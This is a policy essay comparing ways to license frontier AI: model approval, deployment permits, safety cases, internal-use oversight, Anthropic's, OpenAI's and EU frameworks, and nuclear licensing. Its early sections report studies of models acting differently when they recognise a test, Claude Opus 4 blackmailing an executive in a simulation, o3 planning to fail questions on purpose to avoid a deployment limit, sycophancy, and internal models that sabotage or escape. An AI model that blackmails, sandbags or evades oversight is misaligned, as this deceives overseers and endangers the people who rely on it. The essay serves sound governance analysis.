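The main objection to approving each model is that the regulator would need tests it can trust. Even *Certified Safe* concludes that approval could fail without much more research into how to write a complete list of requirements and show that a model meets them. The FAA can require that the expected number of casualties from a commercial space launch not exceed 0.0001, but nobody knows how to calculate a comparable figure for an AI model.

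One problem is that a test measures only what the testers managed to get out of a model, and someone else may get more. For example, researchers discovered that existing models gave better answers when asked to reason step by step. Anyone who had finished testing those models a week earlier would have underestimated what they could do.

Extensive tests can also end without a clear answer. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. It had not established that the model would. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent that July. A regulator with this evidence could have refused approval or approved the models on condition that the safeguards stayed in place.

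Other failures are more basic. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the new version within days because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI later explained that its automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and went ahead.

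Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and human judges scored 0.92. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional office where it could blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. The model resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of runs where it stated that it was being tested. These figures don't prove that the belief caused the difference, but a study by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research later that year found causal evidence that models misbehave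 less when they think they are being tested.

In a case that should worry anyone designing an approval process, OpenAI and Apollo also reported that OpenAI's o3 came across a document stating that the company would not deploy models that scored above 50 percent on a chemistry test. In its written reasoning, o3 planned to get some questions wrong to stay under the limit. Unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers wrote to cheat, o3 planned this without anyone at OpenAI asking it to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded in February that models had become more likely to tell tests from real use, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release.

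This weakens some tests more than others. A model can hide a tendency to misbehave by behaving well during testing. To hide a skill, it has to fail on purpose, and testers can counter that by training it further on the task. Greenblatt and colleagues tried this in 2024 on models they had built to hide a skill unless the user supplied a password. Training on a few examples of the task done well often restored the skill.

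Model approval is most convincing when it deals with particular abilities, as its supporters say. If a model breaks into a realistic computer network during a test, the regulator has strong evidence of danger, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence of safety because a more skilled tester might have got the model to succeed. An approval process that used today's tests would probably stop some dangerous models and approve others.

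### Safety cases and outside evaluators

Rather than relying on test scores alone, a developer could submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Submarine and railway engineers already use safety cases. The developer starts with a main claim, for example that releasing the model to the public will not help amateurs build a biological weapon, and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support. It might argue that the model lacks certain laboratory knowledge, that filters block most of the relevant questions, and that staff can identify and ban users who keep trying. If one test proves unreliable, the other parts of the argument may still hold.

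A safety case can also create false confidence. *Certified Safe* describes a proposal to assign each claim a probability, such as 99.7 percent, and combine the probabilities. If a case depended on ten independent claims, each with that probability, the chance that all ten were true would be about 97 percent. Real claims are rarely independent, since a model that can produce a misleading result on one test may do so on several. A safety case also leaves out any danger its writers did not foresee.

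The company writes the case, so outsiders need to check it. In October 2025 Anthropic published a report arguing that the risk of its deployed models contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low, though not zero. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion but disputed parts of the reasoning. This useful trial of the method came five months after the release of Claude Opus 4, the main model in the report, so it didn't show that outsiders could finish a review in time for a release decision.

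*Certified Safe* says that developing better tests is urgent and should begin before any approval law takes effect. It also suggests that early requirements might rely more on broad principles than on exact scores, because regulators would have little experience and models are still poorly understood. Broad principles would let the board weigh a whole safety case instead of a single result, but developers would be less sure what they had to prove, which is much the same complaint thezvi makes about the Center for AI Policy's bill.

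## The case for permitting each deployment

A safety case has to specify how a model will be used, because the same model can be acceptably safe in one setting and dangerous in another. Supporters of deployment permits would therefore license each deployment separately.

Suppose a model is very good at finding flaws in software. If a developer puts it in a public chatbot, criminals can use it to break into networks, so the developer needs filters that block such requests and staff who watch for accounts that keep trying. A vetted security team needs the skill those filters block, because it has to find the flaws before attackers do. In a hospital, the main danger might be a doctor who trusts a wrong answer about a dose, and a hacking test would not show how often that happens. A regulator that could only approve or reject the whole model would have to either keep it from the security team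 or let everyone use it.

Developers already make these distinctions. OpenAI reserves some of its strongest abilities for experts it has vetted, through Daybreak, a cyber-defense program, and Rosalind, a life-sciences model, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Anthropic let a limited group of partners use Mythos through Project Glasswing while keeping the model from the public.

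A narrow permit would also be easier to revoke, because an agency that would hesitate to shut down a major developer might be willing to end one of its services. The agency could, for example, let a few hospitals use a model at first and allow more to join after reading their incident reports.

### Wide release, a sector or named users

The broadest deployment permit is the license for wide release that Anderljung and colleagues discussed in 2023. By wide release they meant chatbots, interfaces that let other companies build on the model, and published weights. Such a permit comes close to model approval, but it allows for more than a yes or no, because they wanted a risk assessment to determine how a developer may deploy a model, anywhere from no restrictions to no deployment. In many cases the developer would have to add safeguards first, such as more post-training to make the model avoid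 following risky instructions. The developer would repeat the assessment if people discovered significant new abilities after release. But a single permit for wide release covers both a homework helper and a hospital assistant, so the argument about settings gives it little support.

A government could instead require a permit for a particular sector or use. The best-known law organized this way is the European Union's AI Act, which lists "high-risk" uses. These include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. A company that sells an AI system for one of these uses will have to control its risks, document how it works and make sure people can oversee it. Before putting the system on the market, the company must also assess whether it meets the Act's requirements.

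In most of the listed fields, the company will do that assessment itself, so it won't need an official's approval. The rules come closer to requiring a permit when the AI is built into a product that already needs an outside check, as many medical devices do.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Those for stand-alone systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment postponing them came into force six days earlier. They will now start on December 2, 2027, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. Systems embedded in regulated products have until August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Data Protection Report (2026) explains that the delay gives Europe's standards committee time to publish standards on how to comply. The Act became law in August 2024, so the committee will have had more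 than three years. Any government that issues permits by use will face the same task, because it must decide what counts as safe enough for each use, such as hiring, lending or policing.

The narrowest permit names the users, as in the Center for AI Policy's bill. In 2026 US officials approved customers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 one by one. This kind of permit suits a dangerous capability that few people legitimately need. It would be impractical for a product with millions of customers, because someone has to vet each one. Vetting can also fail later, if an approved organization hires the wrong person or loses control of its account.

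### China's filing system

Since 2023, China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required public AI services to go through a government review. Coverage depends on a service's potential influence. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* describes the covered services as those with "social mobilisation capabilities or public opinion attributes". China had used the same criterion before. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a guide from the law firm Han Kun, lists filing duties for influential recommendation algorithms from March 2022 and for tools that generate synthetic media from January 2023.

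Officials call the procedure a filing, but it is a kind of deployment permit, because in practice a covered service can't open to the public without completing it. The company first tests its own service. Under a 2024 technical standard, it must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, from subversion to discrimination. It must also write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95 percent of those it is asked in the test. The company sends its results to the provincial cyberspace office, along with documents such as its user agreement and list of blocked keywords. Provincial officials review the application and try out the service, then pass the application to the national Cyberspace Administration, which makes the final decision and publishes the names of approved services.

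An app that just connects to a model that has already been through this process needs only a simpler registration with local regulators, so one full review can support many products.

In 2025, 446 services completed the national filing and local regulators registered 330 apps, bringing the totals to 748 services and 435 apps (MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026)). Another 48 services and 46 apps followed in January and February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert counted 72 more services and 49 more apps in March and April. Adding these gives 868 services and 530 apps by the end of April.

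So a government can review hundreds of AI services a year, and China's developers have stayed competitive under that review. The counts don't include applications that officials rejected or companies that gave up. They are also weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because most of the review concerns what a chatbot might tell the public. A model could pass by refusing to discuss forbidden political subjects and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. The measures also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a developer can use a new model internally without filing anything.

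### Too many uses to list

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that lawmakers would have to identify the main risks of each use in advance. A general-purpose model has too many uses for that, and future models may enable kinds of science, business and warfare that don't exist yet. Most legislators are generalists with little time to study AI. Rules about use also tend to write today's ideas of how to do a job into law, which can prohibit better methods nobody has thought of yet.

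A regulator could avoid some of this by putting conditions on access instead of listing uses. It might specify which customers can have the model, which tools the model can operate, how long it can work without a person checking, and which requests the filters have to block. China's trigger is similar in that it depends on a service's influence, not on what people ask it to do. But a permit like that would no longer address the doctor and the wrong dose. Fitting a permit more closely to a setting requires someone to know more about that setting beforehand.

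Rules on use can also put most of the compliance work on users. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of Texas House Bill 1709, which legislators seriously considered until mid-March 2025. The bill would have required developers, distributors and corporate users of AI, except small businesses, to write risk management plans and impact assessments for any AI system making decisions that could materially affect a consumer's access to a job, a loan, insurance, health care, education or similar services. Bills with the same basic framework have been proposed in at least a dozen states.

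That sounds reasonable for software that rejects loan applications, but the bill defined a decision to include anything that could have a material effect on access, which covered many small steps before the final choice. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a business that advertises a job on social media. The site's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement, so the business might need an impact assessment just to post it. It might need another if it used a chatbot to help write the job description.

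Their example is a small business, which they say the bill would have exempted, but a larger employer would have faced the same problem. They worry that companies would respond by leaving all AI decisions to senior managers, when new general-purpose technologies usually spread best if many people can experiment with them. Texas later passed a much narrower law that mostly prohibits AI systems built with harmful intent.

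The Texas bill addressed discrimination and required paperwork rather than a permit. It is evidence against making every user responsible for a technology that few of them understand. A permit could put the duties on the company that offers the service. A company selling an AI assistant to hospitals would apply for the permit and monitor the product, and the hospitals would only have to follow the instructions. This works less well when a customer finds its own use for a general chatbot. Under the EU Act, an employer that turns one into a tool for ranking job applicants can take on the legal duties of the company that made it. To prevent such uses, the developer would have to monitor its customers much more closely, which many would not welcome.

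Users can do even less about a flaw that comes from training. As Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, regulating the user of a model makes little sense when the danger is that the model will blackmail or defraud that user.

### Danger before anyone deploys the model

A deployment permit also comes late in a model's life. Thieves may steal the weights before release, and the model may cause harm during training or testing. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warned that an AI agent inside a company could try to sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers or persuade people to help it. Testing before public release would not catch this. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models still in internal testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

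OpenAI's own policies have moved in the same direction. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two levels of dangerous capability. At the "High" level, the company won't deploy a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whatever its plans for deployment. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.)

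A deployment permit cannot cover a training run, so a government worried about training would need a developer license or a model approval that begins earlier. A permit could cover a company's own use of a finished model if the law treated that use as a deployment, but a permit tied to public release does not cover it.

### Models that never leave the company

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect companies to use the most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them. A developer can use a model to do the work of AI researchers, its scarcest and most expensive employees, and a company already in the lead can use the results to extend it. The company then has a reason to keep its best model from competitors.

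The internal version may have fewer safeguards than the public one and more access to the company's systems. Stix and colleagues concentrate on two dangers. The first is that a model secretly pursuing its own goals could spread them while helping to build its successors. The second is that a company could gain so much power from rapid internal progress that it threatened democratic institutions before anyone outside noticed.

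If a law required a permit only for public release, a developer could use a model internally for months without applying for one. Anthropic began using an early version of its Mythos model internally on February 24, 2026, and four months later still had not released the model to the public, according to the blog post *Beware delaying public deployment*.

Such a permit could even make things worse. The same post argues that if a regulator delays public release while internal work continues, the gap between what the company has and what everyone else has seen will grow. If a misaligned model took over a developer's research and built a more powerful successor, the harm might come only after the successor's release, when it could be too late to intervene. The delay would also have given outside researchers, officials and the public less chance to understand what was coming.

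The post makes this argument tentatively and says that delaying release probably reduces the short-term risk of people misusing a dangerous model. Wider release also helps competitors speed up their own AI research. The argument is strongest for models that can do much of a developer's research, and weakest for models whose main danger is that outsiders will use them to make weapons.

### How a permit could cover internal use

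Lawmakers could begin by defining "deploy". Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. In most of them, the word could mean more than public or commercial release, and some explicitly included internal use. A new law could remove the doubt by stating that a developer deploys a model when its employees start using it for ordinary work. Lawmakers would still have to decide what the developer must do before then, which is harder.

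annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a fixed wait. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies one exact set of weights. For a set number of days, perhaps 10 at first and as many as 90 later, it could use those weights only for safety testing. Training could continue in the meantime. The rule would apply once a model became substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, and in an emergency the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident.

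The wait would be simple to check, but it isn't a permit, because the developer could start using the model when the time was up even if the tests had gone badly. It would become a permit if the auditor could refuse to let the developer use the model.

Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would let developers use only publicly released models for their internal research. *Beware delaying public deployment* favors a similar approach for models that can nearly or fully automate AI research. This would close the gap between internal and public models, but it treats the risks of internal and public use as the same. A model that could help a stranger make a pathogen may be much less dangerous if only a few screened employees can use it. The rule would also give developers a strong reason to rush a model's public release so that they could start using it in their research.

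*Managing frontier AI risk*, published by the developer OpenAI on November 18, 2026, gives the most detailed description of a staged review. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model moves to the next stage, it has to pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating the model. In the next stage, employees use the model for real work, and it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI considers this a major change in risk, 日本時事新聞 reports. Before allowing this use, the company tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and how easily people can monitor its behavior. Some of these tests replay past sessions of employees using Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. The company also installs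 the same filters against help with cyberattacks and biological weapons that the public version will have, and it monitors everything the model does for employees, looking especially for attempts to send confidential data outside the company.

Public release brings a much larger and less trustworthy group of users, so OpenAI runs more tests, re-examines the warnings from the internal stage, and has outsiders test its most capable models.

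This resembles a system of deployment permits, with separate decisions for employees and for the public, except that OpenAI gives itself permission. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, may examine the decision at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's leadership could reject the group's recommendations. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged the company to end that power and to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use instead of afterward. As written, the November document meets the second request.

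The government, rather than the developer, could decide whether a model moves from research to staff use. The developer would apply with its test results, a list of the systems the model could reach and a description of its monitoring. The regulator might first allow a small group of employees to use the model on low-risk work, then the whole company, and only later let the model help train its successors. Stix and colleagues recommend similar tiers of access, and sharing detailed safety documents with government agencies before internal deployment.

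The regulator could not require complete evidence before anyone used the model, because some problems appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described how limited use by employees had exposed failures that earlier tests missed, which led the company to pause access and add safeguards. A first permit limited to a few closely monitored users would give the regulator the same kind of information.

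A permit for internal use would be harder to enforce than one for a public product, because only insiders would know that a company's engineers had started using a new model. A regulator would need access to the company's records, whistleblowers, or its own staff on site. OpenAI has started a voluntary version of on-site oversight. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, 2026, announced that four outside organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, would evaluate OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure workspace inside the company. If a law gave assessors like these a right of entry and had them report to the government, the permit for internal use would depend on much the same inspections as a developer license.

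## Proposals that combine the three

A permit for internal use would require inspections of the company, and a developer license would be weak without tests of the company's models. A government might therefore do better to combine the approaches. Even Ball and Ramakrishnan do not argue that the law should regulate only companies.

A combined law could use company size to decide which companies it covers. It could put the duties on the company, because only the company can secure the weights and give testers access. The evidence could come from particular models with their actual safeguards, and an order to stop could apply to whatever was causing the danger.

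The main proposals of 2026 divide the work roughly this way. They show how the parts of a combined license might fit together, though they are not licensing schemes, because a company could go ahead without permission.

### Anthropic's framework

*Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026, would apply to developers that build models taking more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. To be covered, a developer must also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

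The "or" covers companies with high spending and little revenue, which the FRONTIER Act misses. King supports that bill but wants Congress to make the same change to the bill's definition of a very large developer.

Anthropic says its proposal covers models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, but its test is based on operations and dollars. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later. King suggests one such threshold, which would also cover any model that scores high enough on benchmarks chosen by the Commerce Department.

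A covered company would have to write and follow a safety framework, name the officer responsible for it, and certify each year that it had complied. It would need a security program that could withstand attacks by outsiders and its own employees, and it would have to hire or assign people to try to break in.

Every six months the company would publish a report on four dangers: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The report would cover every model the company offered to outsiders, plus any substantially riskier model it used internally. When the company released a significantly more dangerous model, it would also publish a system card describing the model's abilities and test results.

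Within six months of the law's enactment, the company would have to start working with an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the uncensored risk report, examine the company's most capable models and question the company about its safeguards. It would then publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the company's main conclusions. The company could protect its trade secrets but generally could not stop the evaluator from publishing concerns. To discourage companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random in high-stakes cases.

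These duties closely resemble the conditions of a developer license. The proposed grounds for enforcement are more mixed. An agency could act if a company had not completed the required reports or evaluation, had used an unqualified or conflicted evaluator, or had given the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the company, in its risk assessment, or the evaluator found that the models "as deployed" posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards. The same weights might therefore be acceptable only behind strong filters, as under a deployment permit.

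The agency could seek fines and, in extreme cases, make the company restrict access to models already in use. It could also bar the company from deploying more covered models until the company had corrected the violation. For example, if a company gave its evaluator two days with a model and refused to answer questions, the agency could delay the company's next model even if nobody had found anything wrong with it.

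That comes close to suspending a developer license, but the company could keep training models. The framework doesn't settle whether employees could use the new model in the meantime. It never defines "deployment," although it refers elsewhere to models that a developer "deploys internally."

Anthropic is also less firm about these powers than about the duties. It recommends penalties for lying or skipping evaluations under any law. It thinks there should eventually be some way to block or deter unsafe deployments, but lists the agency's power to block them only as a possible approach. It suggests that governments could start with something lighter.

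One optional limit would make the agency go to court for every remedy, perhaps with temporary orders when a catastrophe was imminent. Another would forbid the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. For example, an evaluator might find a model acceptably safe while intelligence officials had classified evidence that terrorists were getting past its safeguards. The agency could question the evaluator's qualifications or access, but it could not seek a remedy based on that evidence alone.

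This limit would protect developers from officials who disliked them, but it would also leave the most important judgment to the developer or to an evaluator the developer had probably hired. Anthropic would like a government agency to be able to do the evaluations eventually. That would largely solve the problem if the agency's findings counted as an independent evaluation.

### The airplane comparison

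Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, alongside the framework. It compares today's frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He wants AI rules modeled on those of agencies like the FAA, with mandatory testing by a qualified third party. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that did not meet high safety standards.

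The framework is looser than the airplane comparison suggests. An airline can't put a new design into service until the FAA has approved it. Under Anthropic's framework, a company would publish its system card when it released the model, and the evaluator would review the company's latest risk report. Nothing in the recommended provisions makes the company wait for an evaluator to finish reviewing a new model, so an agency might discover a violation months after release. A legislature that took the comparison literally would have to add a requirement that models be approved before release.

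The comparison with aviation fits the framework's division of duties better. Aviation regulators oversee manufacturers and airlines as well as aircraft, and Anthropic likewise proposes regulating the company while judging its models.

Amodei doubts that the airplane comparison will last. The most powerful systems may soon look more like nuclear materials that someone could turn into a weapon, and governments may then need stricter measures, which the essay doesn't specify. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes a later Amodei essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which goes further by proposing a deal between the United States and China that would require testing before release and limit how fast developers could use AI to automate AI development. Regulators could not enforce the limit on automation just by testing finished models, because it would restrict the research itself.

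### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

OpenAI's blueprint came out on June 2, eight days before Anthropic's framework. It builds on the state laws. A large developer would publish a safety framework, protect its unreleased weights and hire an outside auditor each year to check its compliance. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI center, would evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would examine each model's abilities and safeguards, and the risks of the deployed system.

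OpenAI's proposal also combines duties on the company with an assessment of each model in the setting where it would be used. CAISI could only recommend changes, and the developer would make the final decision and publish both CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Fatima Faisal Khan, who analyzed the blueprint on behalf of the Institute for Security and Technology, thinks this amounts to a well-funded government testing team attached to a disclosure rule. The rule would be weakest when CAISI had the most work. Khan suggests giving CAISI enough money to keep up, or a limited extension when it falls behind. Under the old 60-day rule for new drugs, the FDA could at least stop a drug by objecting in time.

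Khan sees some value in not letting a single government office control what a company releases. Publicity and the threat of lawsuits may also be enough to deal with many harms, but they are much less convincing as protection against the catastrophes that the blueprint is mainly about.

The blueprint's one firm restriction is on the government's own use of AI. Federal agencies could not run a frontier system on their computers unless the system and its safeguards had together undergone a recognized safety evaluation. This works like a deployment permit for one customer, but as written, the system would not have to pass the evaluation.

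OpenAI would also require periodic outside assessments of how companies use and monitor their models internally, and of their progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure that progress, and that CAISI would develop one with the companies it was measuring. CAISI and those companies would therefore largely decide what counted as dangerous.

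In its August blueprint, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes quarterly reports instead of periodic assessments. Developers would report confidentially on how far they have automated their research and how much human oversight remains, and would have four business days to report a material change.

### Europe's framework and model reports

The European Union already has a combined system in force. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and high-risk uses, and the amendment that postponed the rules for high-risk uses did not postpone those for general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks, secure the model and report serious incidents.

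A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they comply in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, while Meta has refused.

The code's safety chapter requires a company-wide framework and a report on each model. In the framework, the company explains how it will assess risks during a model's life, what level of risk it will accept and who is responsible. In each report, it applies those rules to the model, gives the test results, describes the safeguards, and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. The EU's AI Office should receive the report by the time the model goes on the European market, although a company acting in good faith can sometimes submit a shorter version first and the full one up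 to 15 business days later.

With both a framework and a model report, the AI Office can check whether a company followed rules it had already committed to. A company that wrote only a framework could interpret it generously whenever a profitable model was ready, and one that wrote only a model report could choose its standard of acceptable risk after seeing the test results. Even with both documents, the company still writes the rules and can revise them.

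The AI Office doesn't approve models before release. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on developers of these models. The Commission can evaluate a model itself and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

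All these systems rely on companies to report incidents, because a regulator outside the company may not otherwise learn of them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that the European duty depends heavily on the definition of a "serious incident." Such terms are hard to define. Khan notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later the United States still had no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

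The list in Anthropic's framework includes theft of a model's weights, a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model that deceives its developer outside a test to escape monitoring, if the deception clearly increases the risk of catastrophe.

### Does combining them cost too much?

One objection is that each added layer brings more documents, auditors and officials. Industry critics made this objection to the FRONTIER Act's predecessor, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes one attacking its "aggressive auditing regime."

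The largest developers could probably manage the cost. Under Anthropic's framework, a company that released five models requiring system cards in one year would publish five cards, two risk reports and one certificate of compliance. Only the number of cards would depend on the number of models. Even the smallest covered company would earn $500 million a year from AI or spend $1 billion on research, so it could afford the staff to prepare these documents.

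Lawmakers can also reserve the most demanding checks for the largest companies. The FRONTIER Act has two kinds of review. An auditor can check fairly easily whether a developer followed its own safety framework, but judging whether the framework is good enough takes more work. King compares this to grading an essay, where a professor can quickly see whether a student answered the question but needs much longer to judge the argument. The bill requires the second kind of review only for very large developers.

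Khan warns that audits and evaluations could work like a tollbooth for a startup about to reach the frontier. Americans for Responsible Innovation illustrates its plan with a fictional startup, Unicorn AI, which has spent well over $100 million on training in the past year and is planning a training run at four times the legal threshold. Such a company could pay an auditor, but before the run it would also have to build a security program and hire safety staff, which its established rivals would already have.

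Developers can also spend money on the wrong precautions. Amodei writes that when Anthropic gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements for future models, 95 percent of its compliance effort is likely to go to requirements that matter very little, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. The figure is a rough illustration. A law would be harder to correct than a company policy, and a law with several layers could have several such lists.

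The heaviest burden may fall on the government. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would evaluate models, write standards, certify private assessors and develop a way to measure recursive self-improvement, all with the same few experts. An early version of the House legislation would have given CAISI $100 million a year. Khan thinks that with this much funding, the main constraint would be competing with AI companies for staff. Khan suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government staff could assess them directly instead of first building a private industry of assessors.

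### Who answers for a failure?

The objection about responsibility is more serious. If a model helped criminals shut down a power grid after the FRONTIER Act became law, the developer could point to a favorable report from its licensed verifier. The verifier could reply that the developer hadn't told it everything, and the Commerce Department could explain that the danger hadn't seemed imminent enough for an emergency order. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's summary of the bill, the US attorney general and any participating state attorneys general could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. But they would first have to establish who had broken which rule.

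Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, answers that the bill holds developers and verifiers to the same public standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. A shared standard gives both a reason to be careful, but "adequate" is vague enough that they could still dispute afterward whether they met it.

Anthropic addresses part of the problem by saying that compliance with a federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits under state law, so a favorable review would not excuse the developer. Responsibility is clearest under OpenAI's blueprint, where the developer alone decides whether to release a model, but only because the government gives up the power to stop the release. ARI says the government should keep the authority to act when private evaluators fail, which would let the public blame the government for a model it should have stopped.

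*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would give the government a larger role from the start. Federal agencies would sort models into hazard levels, much as the Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities, and set the safeguards for each level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies to check that the companies had those safeguards. The examiners would have a definite list to work from, and a company would find it harder to blame a vague standard. But the agencies would have six months to publish the levels, which is very little time given how much researchers still disagree about testing.

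A combined license could reduce confusion over responsibility by assigning each decision to one body. The developer would answer for its safeguards, the evaluator for the quality of its tests, and a single agency for approving the model. The agency would need the right to act on its own evidence, because otherwise it could blame the evaluator for the agency's decision.

None of the five systems below gives an agency the final decision before every release. They differ most in what the government can stop afterward or in an emergency.

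| System | Coverage trigger | Who holds the duties | What evaluators or officials judge | What the government can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models above 10^25 operations, plus $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | The developer | The developer's reports and evaluations, and the risk from its models as deployed | As an option: deployment of the developer's further models, and access to existing ones in extreme cases |
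| OpenAI | The most capable models for evaluation; large developers for audits | The developer | The developer's compliance, and each covered model with its safeguards | Only the government's own use of unevaluated systems |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A model presumed to pose systemic risk above 10^25 operations | The developer | The company-wide framework and the risks of each model | A model's availability on the European market |
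| FRONTIER Act | A model above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties based on revenue and spending | The developer | Compliance with the safety framework and, for very large developers, whether it is adequate | Development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | A model at or above 10^26 operations, plus $100 million in yearly training spending | The developer | The developer's safety practices and its models | Development and internal or external use, with a court's approval beyond 72 hours |

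## What nuclear regulators license

Nuclear regulators already combine several kinds of license. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses both the company that runs a reactor and the people at the controls. A manufacturer can also ask the NRC to certify a reactor design before anyone has chosen a place to build it.

### Companies, operators and designs

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a company needs a federal license to build and run a nuclear power plant. It has to show that it has the money and technical skill, that the design is safe and that the site is suitable. The site matters because an accident near a city would endanger more people, and because a reactor near an earthquake fault has to withstand stronger shaking.

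Each license covers one reactor at a particular site. Constellation, the largest US operator, runs more than 20 reactors and needs a separate license for each. A nuclear license is therefore narrower than a developer license for AI, which would cover all of a company's frontier models. It also differs from a model approval because it depends on who will run the reactor as well as on the reactor itself.

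The company can't transfer control of its license, even indirectly by selling itself, without the NRC's written consent. Exelon needed the NRC's approval before it spun off its nuclear plants as Constellation in 2022. A similar rule for AI would let the government review the takeover of a developer before the buyer gained control of the weights.

Control-room operators hold individual licenses under Part 55 of the federal nuclear regulations. They must pass a written exam and a practical test, and each license is valid only for the plant it names. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows why a regulator might examine people as well as equipment. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a misleading control-room light indicated that it had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

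In September 2026 the NRC proposed more flexible licensing of control-room staff, but operators would still need licenses (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

Under Part 52, the NRC can certify a standard design without approving any site or operator. The certification lasts 40 years. A company that applies to build the design can rely on the earlier review, but it still needs its own license. Power companies in Georgia and South Carolina got licenses to build the same certified design, Westinghouse's AP1000. The two Georgia reactors began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, but the South Carolina companies abandoned their partly built reactors in 2017.

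### Which changes need permission

A reactor runs for decades, and in that time engineers replace pumps, rewrite procedures and install new software. If the NRC had to approve every change, it would have little time for anything else. But if companies could change whatever they liked, a plant might eventually have little in common with the one the NRC licensed.

In the nuclear industry, change control rules determine which changes a license holder may make without the regulator's approval. The main US rule is section 50.59 of the nuclear regulations.

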